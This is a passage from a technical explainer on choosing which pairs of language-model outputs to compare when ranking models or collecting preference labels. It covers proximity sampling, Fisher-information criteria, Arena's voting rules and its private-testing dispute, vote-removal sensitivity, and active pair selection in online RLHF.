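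### Matching models of similar strength

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the other approach and concentrates on close contests. It describes a leaderboard that collects votes from people using two apps, one for chatting with characters and one for practical tasks.

A new model starts with *placement matches*. The platform runs a set number of battles between the new model and the model in the middle of the ranking, moves to the upper or lower half depending on the result, and repeats with the middle model of that half. It stops when a win rate is near 50% or when fewer than three models remain. With 49 models, the new model faces at most five or six opponents. Its initial score comes from its win rate against the last opponent.

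This is ordinary binary search, so a wrong result sends the model into the wrong half of the remaining ranking. But a wrong result is likely only when the model and its opponent are close in strength, so the search tends to end next to that opponent, and later votes can correct the score.

After placement, the platform uses *proximity sampling*:

1. For each model, list its neighbours, meaning the models within a set number of Elo points. If there are too few, take the nearest ones.
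2. Draw one model at random, with better odds for models that have seldom met one of their neighbours.
3. Draw an opponent from its neighbours, favouring pairs with few past battles. If the user is to see three responses, draw a third model that is close to both.

In simulations with 100 models spread over 1,000 Elo points, a limit of about 150 points recovered the true scores best. Wang and colleagues also calculated that the total variance of the estimated scores was 37% lower than under random sampling with 10,000 battles, and 32% lower with a million. Random sampling would need about 59% more battles to match the 10,000-battle result.

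These figures are plausible. If scores are spread evenly over 1,000 points, a vote between two models less than 150 points apart carries about 1.8 times as much information as a vote between two models chosen at random. But a very tight limit on the gap makes the scores less accurate, because the platform then has to estimate the gap between distant models by adding up many small gaps, each with its own error.

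The saving also depends on the models differing widely in strength. The top ten models in the November 2026 Arena table are so close that the information per vote varies by less than 1% between pairs, so matching them by strength would save almost no votes.

### What a vote adds to the scores

A more general approach is to calculate how much each possible vote would improve the scores. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with Fisher information and considers two standard goals. *A-optimality* minimises the sum of the variances of the scores, which gives each model a short interval. *D-optimality* minimises the determinant of the scores' covariance matrix, which measures the joint uncertainty in all the scores.

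For D-optimality the calculation is simple. If Vᵢⱼ is the variance of the estimated gap between models i and j, and p is the chance that i wins, then one more vote between them multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by

1 + p(1 − p)Vᵢⱼ.

The best pair to ask about next is the one with the largest p(1 − p)Vᵢⱼ. This favors evenly matched pairs, which have the largest p(1 − p), and pairs whose score gap is still uncertain, which have the largest Vᵢⱼ.

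In the earlier example of thirty votes on items A, B and C, another vote between A and B raises the determinant by 7.1% and reduces the sum of the variances, the A-optimal measure, by 3.2%. A vote between A and C instead raises the determinant by 5.8% and reduces the sum by 3.0%. Comparing neighbours is better by both measures, but with so few votes on every pair the choice hardly matters.

Accounting for the variance of the estimated gap in strength matters more when vote counts are very uneven. For two equally strong models, that variance is about 0.0004 after 10,000 direct votes and 0.4 after ten. A rule based only on p(1 − p) would treat these pairs alike, although another vote is about a thousand times as useful for the pair with ten votes.

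Liu and colleagues report that their method gave more efficient and more reliable results than existing approaches on simulated and real data. Frauen and colleagues also use A-optimality, but they choose pairs according to the prompt and can leave a prompt unlabelled. Their method gives every pair a guaranteed minimum chance of selection, which helps with the bias discussed below.

### When a close contest is not worth settling

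Even matches are the most informative about scores, but they can be the least informative about order.

Suppose we want to learn the order of the sixteen candidate answers, and the judge is right 75% of the time on every pair. If the order of two answers is a toss-up given the votes so far, another vote on them provides 0.19 bits of information about which is better. If one is already 90% likely to be better, another vote provides 0.07 bits, and at 99% it provides 0.008. Asking about the pairs whose order is most in doubt therefore maximises the expected information about the ranking.

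That works because this judge stays accurate on close pairs. Real judges do little better than chance when two models are nearly equal. If we know that two models are seven Elo points apart but not which is ahead, a vote provides only about 0.0003 bits of information about which one it is. A rule that maximises information about scores could still choose this pair, because the models are almost perfectly evenly matched.

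Confirming the seven-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon would take about 25,900 direct votes. The same number of votes could place 22 new models to within 20 points each, if their opponents had similar strength and precise scores. Someone who picked the weaker Gemini model by mistake would get the preferred answer 49% of the time instead of 51%. For most buyers, scoring the new models is a better use of the votes, though a company that wants to advertise first place may prefer to confirm the gap.

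A tester can avoid using many comparisons on such ties by deciding the smallest gap that matters, as with the tolerant sorting methods in the previous section, and moving on once the interval for a gap lies within that limit.

### Running a tournament

A knockout tournament produces close matches without estimating any scores, because the winners of early rounds meet each other later. It takes m − 1 comparisons per prompt for m models, and repeating it over many prompts builds a record for every model.

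*Arena-Lite* (2024) compares a tournament-based evaluation with the common practice of judging every model against one baseline. The tournaments gave more accurate rankings with fewer comparisons, in both modelling and experiments.

Comparing two models through a baseline takes more votes than comparing them directly. If the two models are almost equally strong and each beats the baseline 91% of the time, measuring the gap between them takes about twelve times as many votes, compared with four times as many when the baseline is as strong as they are. A tournament eliminates half the models after one match on each prompt, so its scores are less precise at the bottom than at the top, but this is fine for someone looking for the best model.

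### Choosing the prompt instead of the pair

Two models may answer most prompts almost identically, and a comparison of identical answers teaches nothing. Some methods therefore choose the prompts.

In a *maximum discrepancy competition*, judges see the prompts on which two models' responses differ most. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, first had every model answer a large pool of prompts. For each pair of models, they then selected prompts one at a time by minimising

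M(response 1, response 2) + λM(prompt, prompts already chosen),

where M measures similarity of meaning and λ sets how strongly the method avoids similar prompts. People then chose the better response or declared a tie, and the team calculated Elo ratings from the results.

Eight models form 28 pairs, so K prompts per pair require 28K comparisons for each skill, regardless of the pool's size. Adding a ninth model requires another 8K comparisons. The study covered scientific knowledge, mathematical reasoning, writing and coding, and ranked GPT-4-Turbo first overall with 1132 points and Gemini-Pro second with 1107. In the 2025 version of the paper, Feng and colleagues report that the method reliably reproduced a "golden" reference ranking with a minimal set of prompts. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) adapts the approach to reward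 models.

Responses can differ a great deal and still be equally good, as two poems on the same subject might be. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such ties contribute less to the ranking. A bigger problem is that the selected prompts do not represent ordinary use. If A is slightly better on everyday requests and much worse on a few strange ones, judges will mostly see the strange ones. As with Lee's screening method, the test can become more sensitive but measure something different.

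*LLM Selector* looks for the single best model for a given pool of prompts. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models*, start by treating every candidate as equally likely to be the best. They then repeat four steps:

1. Predict the verdicts on each remaining prompt with ten crude automatic judges, which favour responses whose wording resembles that of the other candidates.
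2. Choose the prompt whose predicted verdicts would leave the least uncertainty about which model is best.
3. Have the real judge compare each candidate's response to that prompt with a baseline model's response.
4. Multiply each candidate's probability of being the best by one factor if it won, another if it drew and a third if it lost, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

If the factors are 0.7 for a win, 0.1 for a draw and 0.2 for a loss, a candidate that wins gains a factor of 3.5 over one that loses. When the budget runs out, the method returns the candidate with the highest win rate on the chosen prompts.

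Durmazkeser and colleagues compared LLM Selector with five other ways of choosing prompts, including random choice, on six benchmarks. To find the best model in every trial, LLM Selector needed 58% fewer prompts than the best alternative on Arena-Hard, 50% fewer on the medical benchmark MediQA and 40% fewer on MT-Bench. It needed about as many on the other three. This comparison is demanding because the best alternative varied between benchmarks, and nobody would know in advance which to use. On AlpacaEval, LLM Selector needed 7% more prompts than the best alternative to find a model within one percentage point of the best win rate.

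These savings are in prompts, and each prompt requires many comparisons. Arena-Hard had 68 models, so one prompt could take 67 comparisons with the baseline, or about $117 at $1.75 per human comparison. The experiments used LLM judges, and "best" meant the model that the same judge would have preferred after seeing the whole pool, so the results don't show how many prompts it would take to find the model that people prefer.

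### Choosing pairs for prompt routing

A *prompt router* sends each request to the model most likely to answer it well, so it needs a separate ranking for each kind of prompt. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, November 2026) proposes a way to collect the comparisons for these rankings.

One method starts with a warm-up on random pairs. It then estimates each pair's win rate p for the current type of prompt and draws the next pair with probability proportional to p(1 − p). A pair that splits 50–50 is thus nearly three times as likely to be drawn as one that splits 90–10. The method also keeps every estimated win rate away from 0 and 1, so that every pair can still be drawn, and corrects the final scores for errors in the Bradley–Terry model.

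In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, the method often did much better than choosing pairs uniformly at random. Three existing rules, based on entropy, informative pairs and double Thompson sampling, sometimes did worse than random choice. Roy's team suggests that rules designed for other objectives may not work well for this one.

Roy and colleagues then replayed real votes and measured how often the learned rankings agreed with the judges' choices. On MT-Bench, with six models and 100 comparisons, active selection reached nearly 80% agreement, while random selection was barely better than guessing. Active selection also did substantially better on about 33,000 older votes from Chatbot Arena. But on newer Arena votes between five strong models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, the two methods performed about equally, and neither did much better than guessing after 300 comparisons.

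The strong models showed no gain, as the formula predicts. When every pair is nearly even, p(1 − p) is almost constant, so the rule reduces to random sampling. The size of the gain on MT-Bench is harder to explain. In Lee's analysis of MT-Bench, the stronger model in the median pair won about 78% of the time. The rule would choose an even pair only 1.5 times as often as the median pair, which seems unlikely to raise agreement from near chance to 80%. Part of the gain may come from how the scores were fitted or from the particular runs.

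Roy and colleagues also point out that their rule ignores how many votes a pair already has. If two equally even pairs have 100 and 80 votes, the next vote should go to the pair with 80, but the rule gives them equal chances. Chatbot Arena's 2024 formula doesn't have this problem.

### One person ranking one list

Similar choices arise when one person wants to rank a list, such as draft titles. Niederman's program Fullrank shows the person two items at a time. It gives each item a score with a normal prior and uses Thurstone's normal curve for the chance that one item beats another. The answers determine a *posterior*, a probability distribution over all possible sets of scores. The program can sample from it to estimate, for example, how likely each item is to be the best.

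For the three items with thirty votes, a similar calculation using the Bradley–Terry fit and no prior gives a probability of about 90% that A is the best item and about 81% that the whole order is A, B, C.

Ideally, Fullrank would ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. In practice, it uses a shortcut and picks the pair whose score gap has the least lopsided posterior. Niederman says that this seems to work well, but that he has no proof and that it fails for some priors.

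The user stops when the posterior is concentrated enough. The natural measure of concentration is the entropy of the whole posterior, but Niederman found it prohibitively slow to compute, so probabilities estimated from samples are more practical. Drawing a sample takes a few milliseconds with up to about 100 comparisons and about 50 milliseconds with up to 200. That is fast enough for a short personal list, but merge sort needed 640 answers for the sixteen candidates, which is well outside this range.

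Fullrank is a Bayesian alternative to Resorter, a tool by the writer Gwern that fits Bradley–Terry scores by maximum likelihood. According to Niederman, Resorter chooses pairs with imperfect heuristics, has no principled way to estimate how accurate its ranking is or decide when to stop, and can't give the probability that an item is the best. Gwern replied that Resorter was a "quick-and-dirty" script and that slow response times were a major reason for not trying Bayesian methods. Fullrank also chooses pairs with a heuristic, so its clearest advantage is that it can report how uncertain the ranking is.

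### Bias from following the results

Active selection makes the amount of data on each item depend on earlier results, which can bias simple averages. Suppose a tester gives each new model four votes but drops any model that loses the first two. A model with a true win rate of 50% will lose the first two a quarter of the time and be dropped with a recorded win rate of 0%. Averaged over all cases, its recorded win rate is 44% instead of 50%.

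Inverse-probability weights can correct this bias if every pair keeps a known chance of selection. Chatbot Arena's formula meets this condition because it sets the probabilities for a random draw, but a rule that always picks the single best pair does not. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, maximum likelihood doesn't need these weights to fit it in large samples, because the likelihood is the same whatever rule chose the pairs.

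Another solution is to keep choosing opponents at random. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) looks for the models that no single rival beats on every skill. Like Heckel and colleagues' active ranking, its algorithm keeps settled models as possible opponents, so the average win rate it is estimating never changes and the estimates need no reweighting.

Shan and colleagues report that their method needs substantially fewer comparisons than uniform sampling on Arena votes, but its guarantee still requires many. With ten models, three skills, a 5% chance of failure and the default settings, a model whose status depends on a difference of 0.1 in average win rate needs about 22,500 comparisons on each skill.

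### Waiting for answers

Active selection also takes time, because each choice depends on earlier answers. Sorting the sixteen candidates by merge sort can require 26 comparisons in sequence, even when separate merges run in parallel. At 109 minutes per expert judgment, that is 47 hours of work from start to finish, even if 33 experts judge each comparison simultaneously. Enough experts could judge all 120 pairs in parallel and finish within two hours, but this would take far more judgments for the same reliability.

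When many judges work at once, a rule that always picks the best pair would give them all the same pair. Drawing pairs at random spreads the work out. Shan and colleagues' algorithm works in phases and needs new decisions only between phases, while Roy and colleagues designed theirs for data that arrives in batches.

Computation can cause delays too. According to the pairwiseLLM guide *within set adaptive design*, the software updates TrueSkill ratings, which are fast to compute, after every answer and uses them to choose the next pair. It refits a slower Bayesian model separately.

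### Tests that assume the model is right

Matching models of similar strength relies heavily on the scoring model. If six models form a ladder in which each beats the next 64% of the time, a gap of 100 Elo points, Bradley–Terry predicts that the top model beats the bottom one 95% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, a platform that compares only neighbours will never detect the error, whereas random sampling would include some direct matches between the two.

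The simulations by Chiang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues can't reveal this problem, because both groups generated votes from a Bradley–Terry model and then fitted the same model to them. Roy and colleagues included a simulation in which the model was wrong, and active selection still beat random choice.

| Method | Compared with | Source of the votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Random pairs | Simulated from fitted scores | 35% fewer votes for win rates, 5% fewer for scores |
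| Wang and colleagues | Random pairs | Simulated from invented scores | 37% lower variance at 10,000 battles |
| Durmazkeser and colleagues | Best of five other rules | LLM judges | 40–58% fewer prompts on three benchmarks, about level on three |
| Roy and colleagues | Random pairs | Replayed human and LLM judgments | Large gains on two older datasets, none among five strong models |

Replaying old votes avoids assuming a scoring model, but it can only use comparisons that someone has already made. Roy and colleagues had to draw a new prompt whenever the data contained no vote for the pair and prompt type they wanted.

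Wang and colleagues also resampled real votes from their live platform and found that ratings based on proximity sampling varied substantially less than ratings based on uniform sampling. This supports the claim that matching makes scores more precise, but it doesn't show that the scores predict contests between distant models. Testing that would require setting aside some randomly chosen pairs and checking the predictions against them.

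## Public leaderboards built from votes

Arena, the best-known leaderboard built from public votes, has tried both active and nearly random selection of the model pairs that voters compare. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

### From a prompt to a score

A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and can keep chatting before voting if the choice is unclear. In the data LMSYS collected up to January 2024, the average answer was 269 tokens, or about 200 words, so a typical vote required far less reading than the seven-minute comparisons in the first section.

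Arena then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. Before fitting scores, Arena removes several kinds of vote:

- Votes on very common prompts, beyond a limited number for each prompt. This removes about 10% of all votes.
- Votes from conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, which make up less than 4%.
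- Votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS proposed comparing each of a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pair and testing whether the differences add up to more than chance.

The remaining votes go into the reweighted Bradley–Terry fit described in the second section.

Since May 2026, some votes have come from people who did not ask for a comparison. Arena turns 10% of direct chats, in which someone is talking to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Models from the same company as the one already in the conversation had an advantage in these votes, so Arena added a term to the fit to remove this advantage. The new votes also involve longer and harder prompts, so a model's score can shift even if the model has not changed.

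### Nine million votes, but few for the newest models

In January 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes on about 50 models and was collecting 1,000 to 2,000 a day. By May 2025 LMArena had over 3 million votes. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard alone showed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models, according to Arena (2026). That is an average of about 8,700 new votes a day since January 2024. A small part of the growth comes from a change in August 2025, when Arena began including votes on retired models in the total.

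Each vote involves two models, so the total averages about 43,000 votes per listed model. The newest models have far fewer. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in Arena's own table of 22 November, but it had only 4,255 votes in IT之家's weekly rankings summary of 30 November, cited in the third section. Gemini 4 Argon had 28,856 in the same summary. If a model's opponents are about as strong as it is and have precise scores, its 95% interval after n votes is roughly ±680/√n Elo points, which is ±10 for Carbon and ±4 for Argon. Reweighting widens the real intervals somewhat, and ties narrow them. By this estimate, Carbon's interval is about 20 points wide, and 26 points separate first place from tenth on the leaderboard.

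Rankings for particular kinds of prompt are even less certain because they use fewer votes. Arena (2026) put Carbon one point ahead of the runner-up for software and IT prompts, based on 3,086,586 votes. That is a third of all votes, so the intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as those for the overall ranking. Arena's Expert leaderboard uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most depth and specificity, which makes its intervals more than four times as wide. Arena reports that these prompts separate models more sharply, but the gaps between models would have to be more than four times as large to be as clear as in the overall ranking.

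### How Arena rations votes

By May 2025, LMArena had replaced the 2024 active rule, described in the previous section, with fixed weights. A new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes, models in the top ten had 3, and most others had 1.

Suppose there are 50 models in rotation, ten leading and two new, and the chance of drawing a model is proportional to its weight. A new model appears in about 13% of battles, a leading one in 8% and any other in 2.6%, compared with 4% each under equal sampling. At 10,000 votes a day, a new model gets its 3,000 votes in a little over two days instead of a week. The other 38 models get fewer votes than under equal sampling, so their intervals are about 25% wider.

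Two leading models also meet nine times as often as two older ones, so the fixed weights direct many votes to close contests at the top without requiring any variance estimates. But if the fit then reweights the votes so that every pair counts equally, each model's score loses about as much precision as it would with a fifth fewer votes.

The policy Arena published in April 2026 is looser. Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments such as extra battles for new or leading models. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before listing a model. At 1,000 votes the interval is about ±22 points, so a new model listed in the middle of the top ten could belong anywhere in the top ten. Every battle includes at least one public model, and up to 80% of battles can include an unreleased one.

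LMArena said it gave leading models extra weight to improve visitors' experience. Its reasons for dropping the active rule can only be inferred, but the rule was of little use to a leaderboard that publishes scores, since in LMSYS's simulation it reduced the votes needed for accurate scores by only 5%. Arena's judges are unpaid and can leave at any time, so if an efficient rule shows them dull match-ups and they cast 5% fewer votes, the benefit disappears. Equal chances are also easier to defend to a company that suspects unfair treatment. Under the active rule, a model's exposure depends on estimates that change with every vote, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the rule is working as described.

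### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena was treating companies unequally. They examined about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

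The team found that individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while models from the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. These are the highest daily rates in a sample of about 5,800 battles collected over three months, or about 65 a day if the team collected them evenly. Daily rates based on so few battles are noisy, and the highest of them tends to be too high, so 34% probably overstates how often those models usually appeared. Noise alone is unlikely to have produced a tenfold difference, however.

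A company also gets more data when its model appears more often, because a company that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7%.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, and that the largest companies happen to have several of the best. It also said that the study undercounted open models, putting their share at 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' own figure for open-weight models brings the total to about 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree about the data.

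The main dispute was over private testing. Companies could test unreleased models on Arena under code names, see the scores and choose which version to release. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private Meta models in the month before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google had 10 private models on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none.

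LMArena replied that any provider could test as many models as capacity allowed, that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow all providers to test several variants. This suggests the earlier policy was unclear on the point, which would have favoured companies already in close contact with LMArena.

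Singh and colleagues also tested whether companies can use Arena data to raise their scores. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes. The experiment shows that training on Arena prompts helps with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many points this would add to a model's score on Arena itself.

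### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests N equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Each score is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation s, so choosing the highest tends to select a large positive error. On average, the published score is too high by c × s, where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of c is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

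With evenly matched opponents, s is about 347/√n Elo points after n votes, which gives these average inflations:

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, about 50 points from 20 variants in one case and about 100 points from ten in another. To produce those gains, the variants' scores would need standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points, but the error after 1,000 votes is about 11. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from assumed differences in quality between variants. LMArena made a similar objection, calling the variance in the simulation arbitrary.

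If the variants differ in true score, part of the gain is real. When their true scores have standard deviation τ, the best observed score exceeds the average true score by c√(τ² + s²), and a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of this lead is real. With 27 variants, τ = 15 and 1,000 votes each, the winner appears to be 37 points better than the average variant, but 13 of those points are luck and 24 are real.

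Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They submitted the same version of Aya-Vision-8B twice, and it scored 1069 under one name and 1052 under the other, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out that the intervals overlapped. With intervals that wide, identical models would differ by at least 17 points more than a quarter of the time. But a company that published only the 1069 would still gain several places by luck. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that is probably at least partly real.

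LMArena argued that helping companies find their best model is good, and that fresh votes soon remove the inflation. If the test votes stay in the record, the inflation shrinks in proportion to their share of the total. A model that gained 13 points by luck over 3,000 test votes would still have about 8 of them after 2,000 fresh votes, but only about 1 after 27,000. The inflation matters most at launch, when a new model has few fresh votes and the most publicity. Fresh votes don't remove the genuine part of the gain, which reflects what Arena's voters like. That part goes to whichever companies test the most variants.

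Arena has since changed several of its rules. In May 2025 LMArena said explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants. If a company had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena began marking the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025 Arena has applied a similar "preliminary" label to any model that it tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. It also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier counted 205 models that had stopped appearing in battles without notice, while the official list had 47.

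Arena did not adopt their two main proposals on private testing, to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Under the April 2026 policy, a provider can still withdraw an unreleased model and keep its results private. Providers cannot do this with a public model, because Arena finishes any test it has started on one and publishes the score.

### When two votes decide first place

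A ranking can also depend on a few unusual votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, developed a way to find the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top of a leaderboard. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they use an approximation:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores and start with the closest pair of models on either side of the cutoff, such as first and second place.
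2. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between them, including votes on other pairs.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a set limit.
4. Refit the scores on the remaining votes to check whether the order has really changed. If not, try the next closest pair.

The last step means that every reversal they report is real, though the search may miss smaller sets that would also work.

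In a sample of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to change first place from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

Such upsets have the most influence because a vote affects a score in proportion to how surprising the result is. Losing to an opponent that a model should beat 95% of the time lowers its score nearly twice as much as losing to an equal. Even so, if a leading model has 5,000 votes that each carry 0.2 units of information, removing two such losses raises its score by only about a third of an Elo point. The two versions of GPT-4 were therefore practically tied, and readers who took the confidence intervals into account would not have relied on their order.

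Intervals don't remove the problem completely. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where the intervals put one model alone in first place, but removing a small fraction of the votes meant it was no longer alone there. The table shows how many votes had to be removed to change which model had the highest score.

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
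| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Comparing percentages is slightly biased against large leaderboards. With more votes, a smaller lead is statistically significant, so a smaller share of the votes can overturn an equally certain result. Dividing the number of votes needed by the square root of the total, instead of by the total, roughly corrects for this. MT-bench is still the most stable by this measure, and Chatbot Arena the least.

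Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since MT-bench was also more stable than the other leaderboards when an LLM did the judging. A simpler explanation is that MT-bench has only six models and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were further apart than two versions of GPT-4. Neither human nor LLM judges consistently gave more stable rankings.

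Adding votes can distort a leaderboard as much as removing them. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues showing that a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top rankings on Chatbot Arena. In 2025, LMArena's defences included automated bot checks and a daily limit on votes from each IP address.

### Arena's customers

Arena makes its money from some of the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed performance analysis, based on its users' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 annualized revenue from these sales was $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026).

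Arena says the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use, and that it is filling this role. Its ranking code is public, and customers would have little reason to pay for its data if they stopped trusting it. One concern is that large developers are both its main subjects and potential buyers, which gives Arena a reason to please them when it decides how many private tests to run or which models to show more often. Singh and colleagues had already complained that commercial companies benefited most from the public's free votes. Their data ends in April 2025, before the paid service began, so it can't show whether paying customers get better treatment.

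Outsiders could check some of this if they had the votes. In May 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its April 2026 policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". Outsiders can use a partial release to check the scoring method, but not to confirm every published score.

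## Collecting preference labels to train language models

Companies collect comparisons to improve their models as well as to rank them. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. The language model writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and judges choose the better response in each pair.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices, or *preference labels*.
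3. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it writes responses with higher rewards.

The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)),

averaged over the labelled pairs, where σ is the logistic curve. This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood from the second section, with the reward as the score. A leaderboard estimates one score per model, but a reward model has to work out each score from the text.

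In the third step, developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, because the reward model can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in its training data.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as a constant β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began, and uses this reward in the same formula.

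### Labels must carry over to new responses

Methods that reduce the comparisons needed to rank a fixed list may not do the same for training a reward model. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated the ranking of 100 items. Their best method, a tournament that favours pairs whose result is hard to predict, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. But they point out that a reward model must do more than predict preferences between labelled items, because training also needs a reward signal for the individual tokens of a response.

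Repeating questions is also less necessary in training. To sort the sixteen candidate answers, a tester had to ask about the same pair until the majority was reliable. Each training label usually concerns a new prompt, and errors can average out across similar pairs because all the labels adjust the same weights.

The reward model mainly needs to be accurate about responses that the language model might write, and these change during training. In *offline* collection, the original model writes all the responses and judges label them before training starts. In *online* collection, judges compare responses in batches during training, and the latest version of the model writes each batch.

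### One question out of 120

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team combined online collection with active selection. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, with nine billion parameters. Their method handles prompts in batches of 64:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward estimates predicts the result of every possible pair.
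3. The judge sees the pair whose predicted result varies most across the ensemble.
4. The 64 answers update the reward estimates.
5. The new reward model updates the language model, which then writes the responses for the next batch.

As in the running example, sixteen responses make 120 pairs. Finding the best answer in that example took 117 judgments, but here the judge answers only one question per prompt.

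The 100 estimates share one large network and a main estimate of the reward. Each adds to this main estimate the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. The random networks make the estimates disagree about unfamiliar responses, and training reduces the disagreement where there are labels. Together, the small networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

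An average prediction of 50% can come from estimates that agree or from estimates that disagree. If all 100 estimates for a pair are 50%, the responses are probably about equally good, and another label would add little information. If half the estimates are 10% and half are 90%, a label would help show which half is right.

In one of the team's examples, the task is to give the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

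The method updates the language model by raising or lowering the probability of each response in proportion to a signal, p − ½, where p is the response's estimated chance of beating the other response in the pair. If p = 0.7 for the better response, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. With earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every signal. A nudge of 0.01 would change the signals to +0.21 and −0.19. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

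### How much comes from choosing the pairs

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched offline training on 200,000 labels. At $1.75 per human comparison, using the method would reduce the labeling cost from $350,000 to less than $35,000.

That saving combines online learning with pair selection. To separate them, Asghari and colleagues compared four methods:

- *Offline RLHF* collects all the labels on responses from the original model.
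- *Periodic RLHF* retrains the models after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, and uses the new language model to write the next responses.
- *Online RLHF* updates both models after every batch, but shows the judge two of the 16 responses at random.
- *Information-directed exploration* is the full method, which chooses the pair with the ensemble.

The difference between online RLHF and the full method is the best measure of what pair selection adds. The team concludes that online learning and selection each bring large gains, but reports the tenfold figure only for the two combined. A company that already collects labels online should therefore expect to save less than 90% by adding selection.

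Some of the gain from online learning may come from extra updates to the language model, rather than from when the labels arrive. The online versions also train the model on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards out of 16, and on a second batch of prompts that needs no labels, while offline RLHF trains it on random pairs of responses. A developer could try these extra updates without changing how it collects labels.

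### A reward model in place of people

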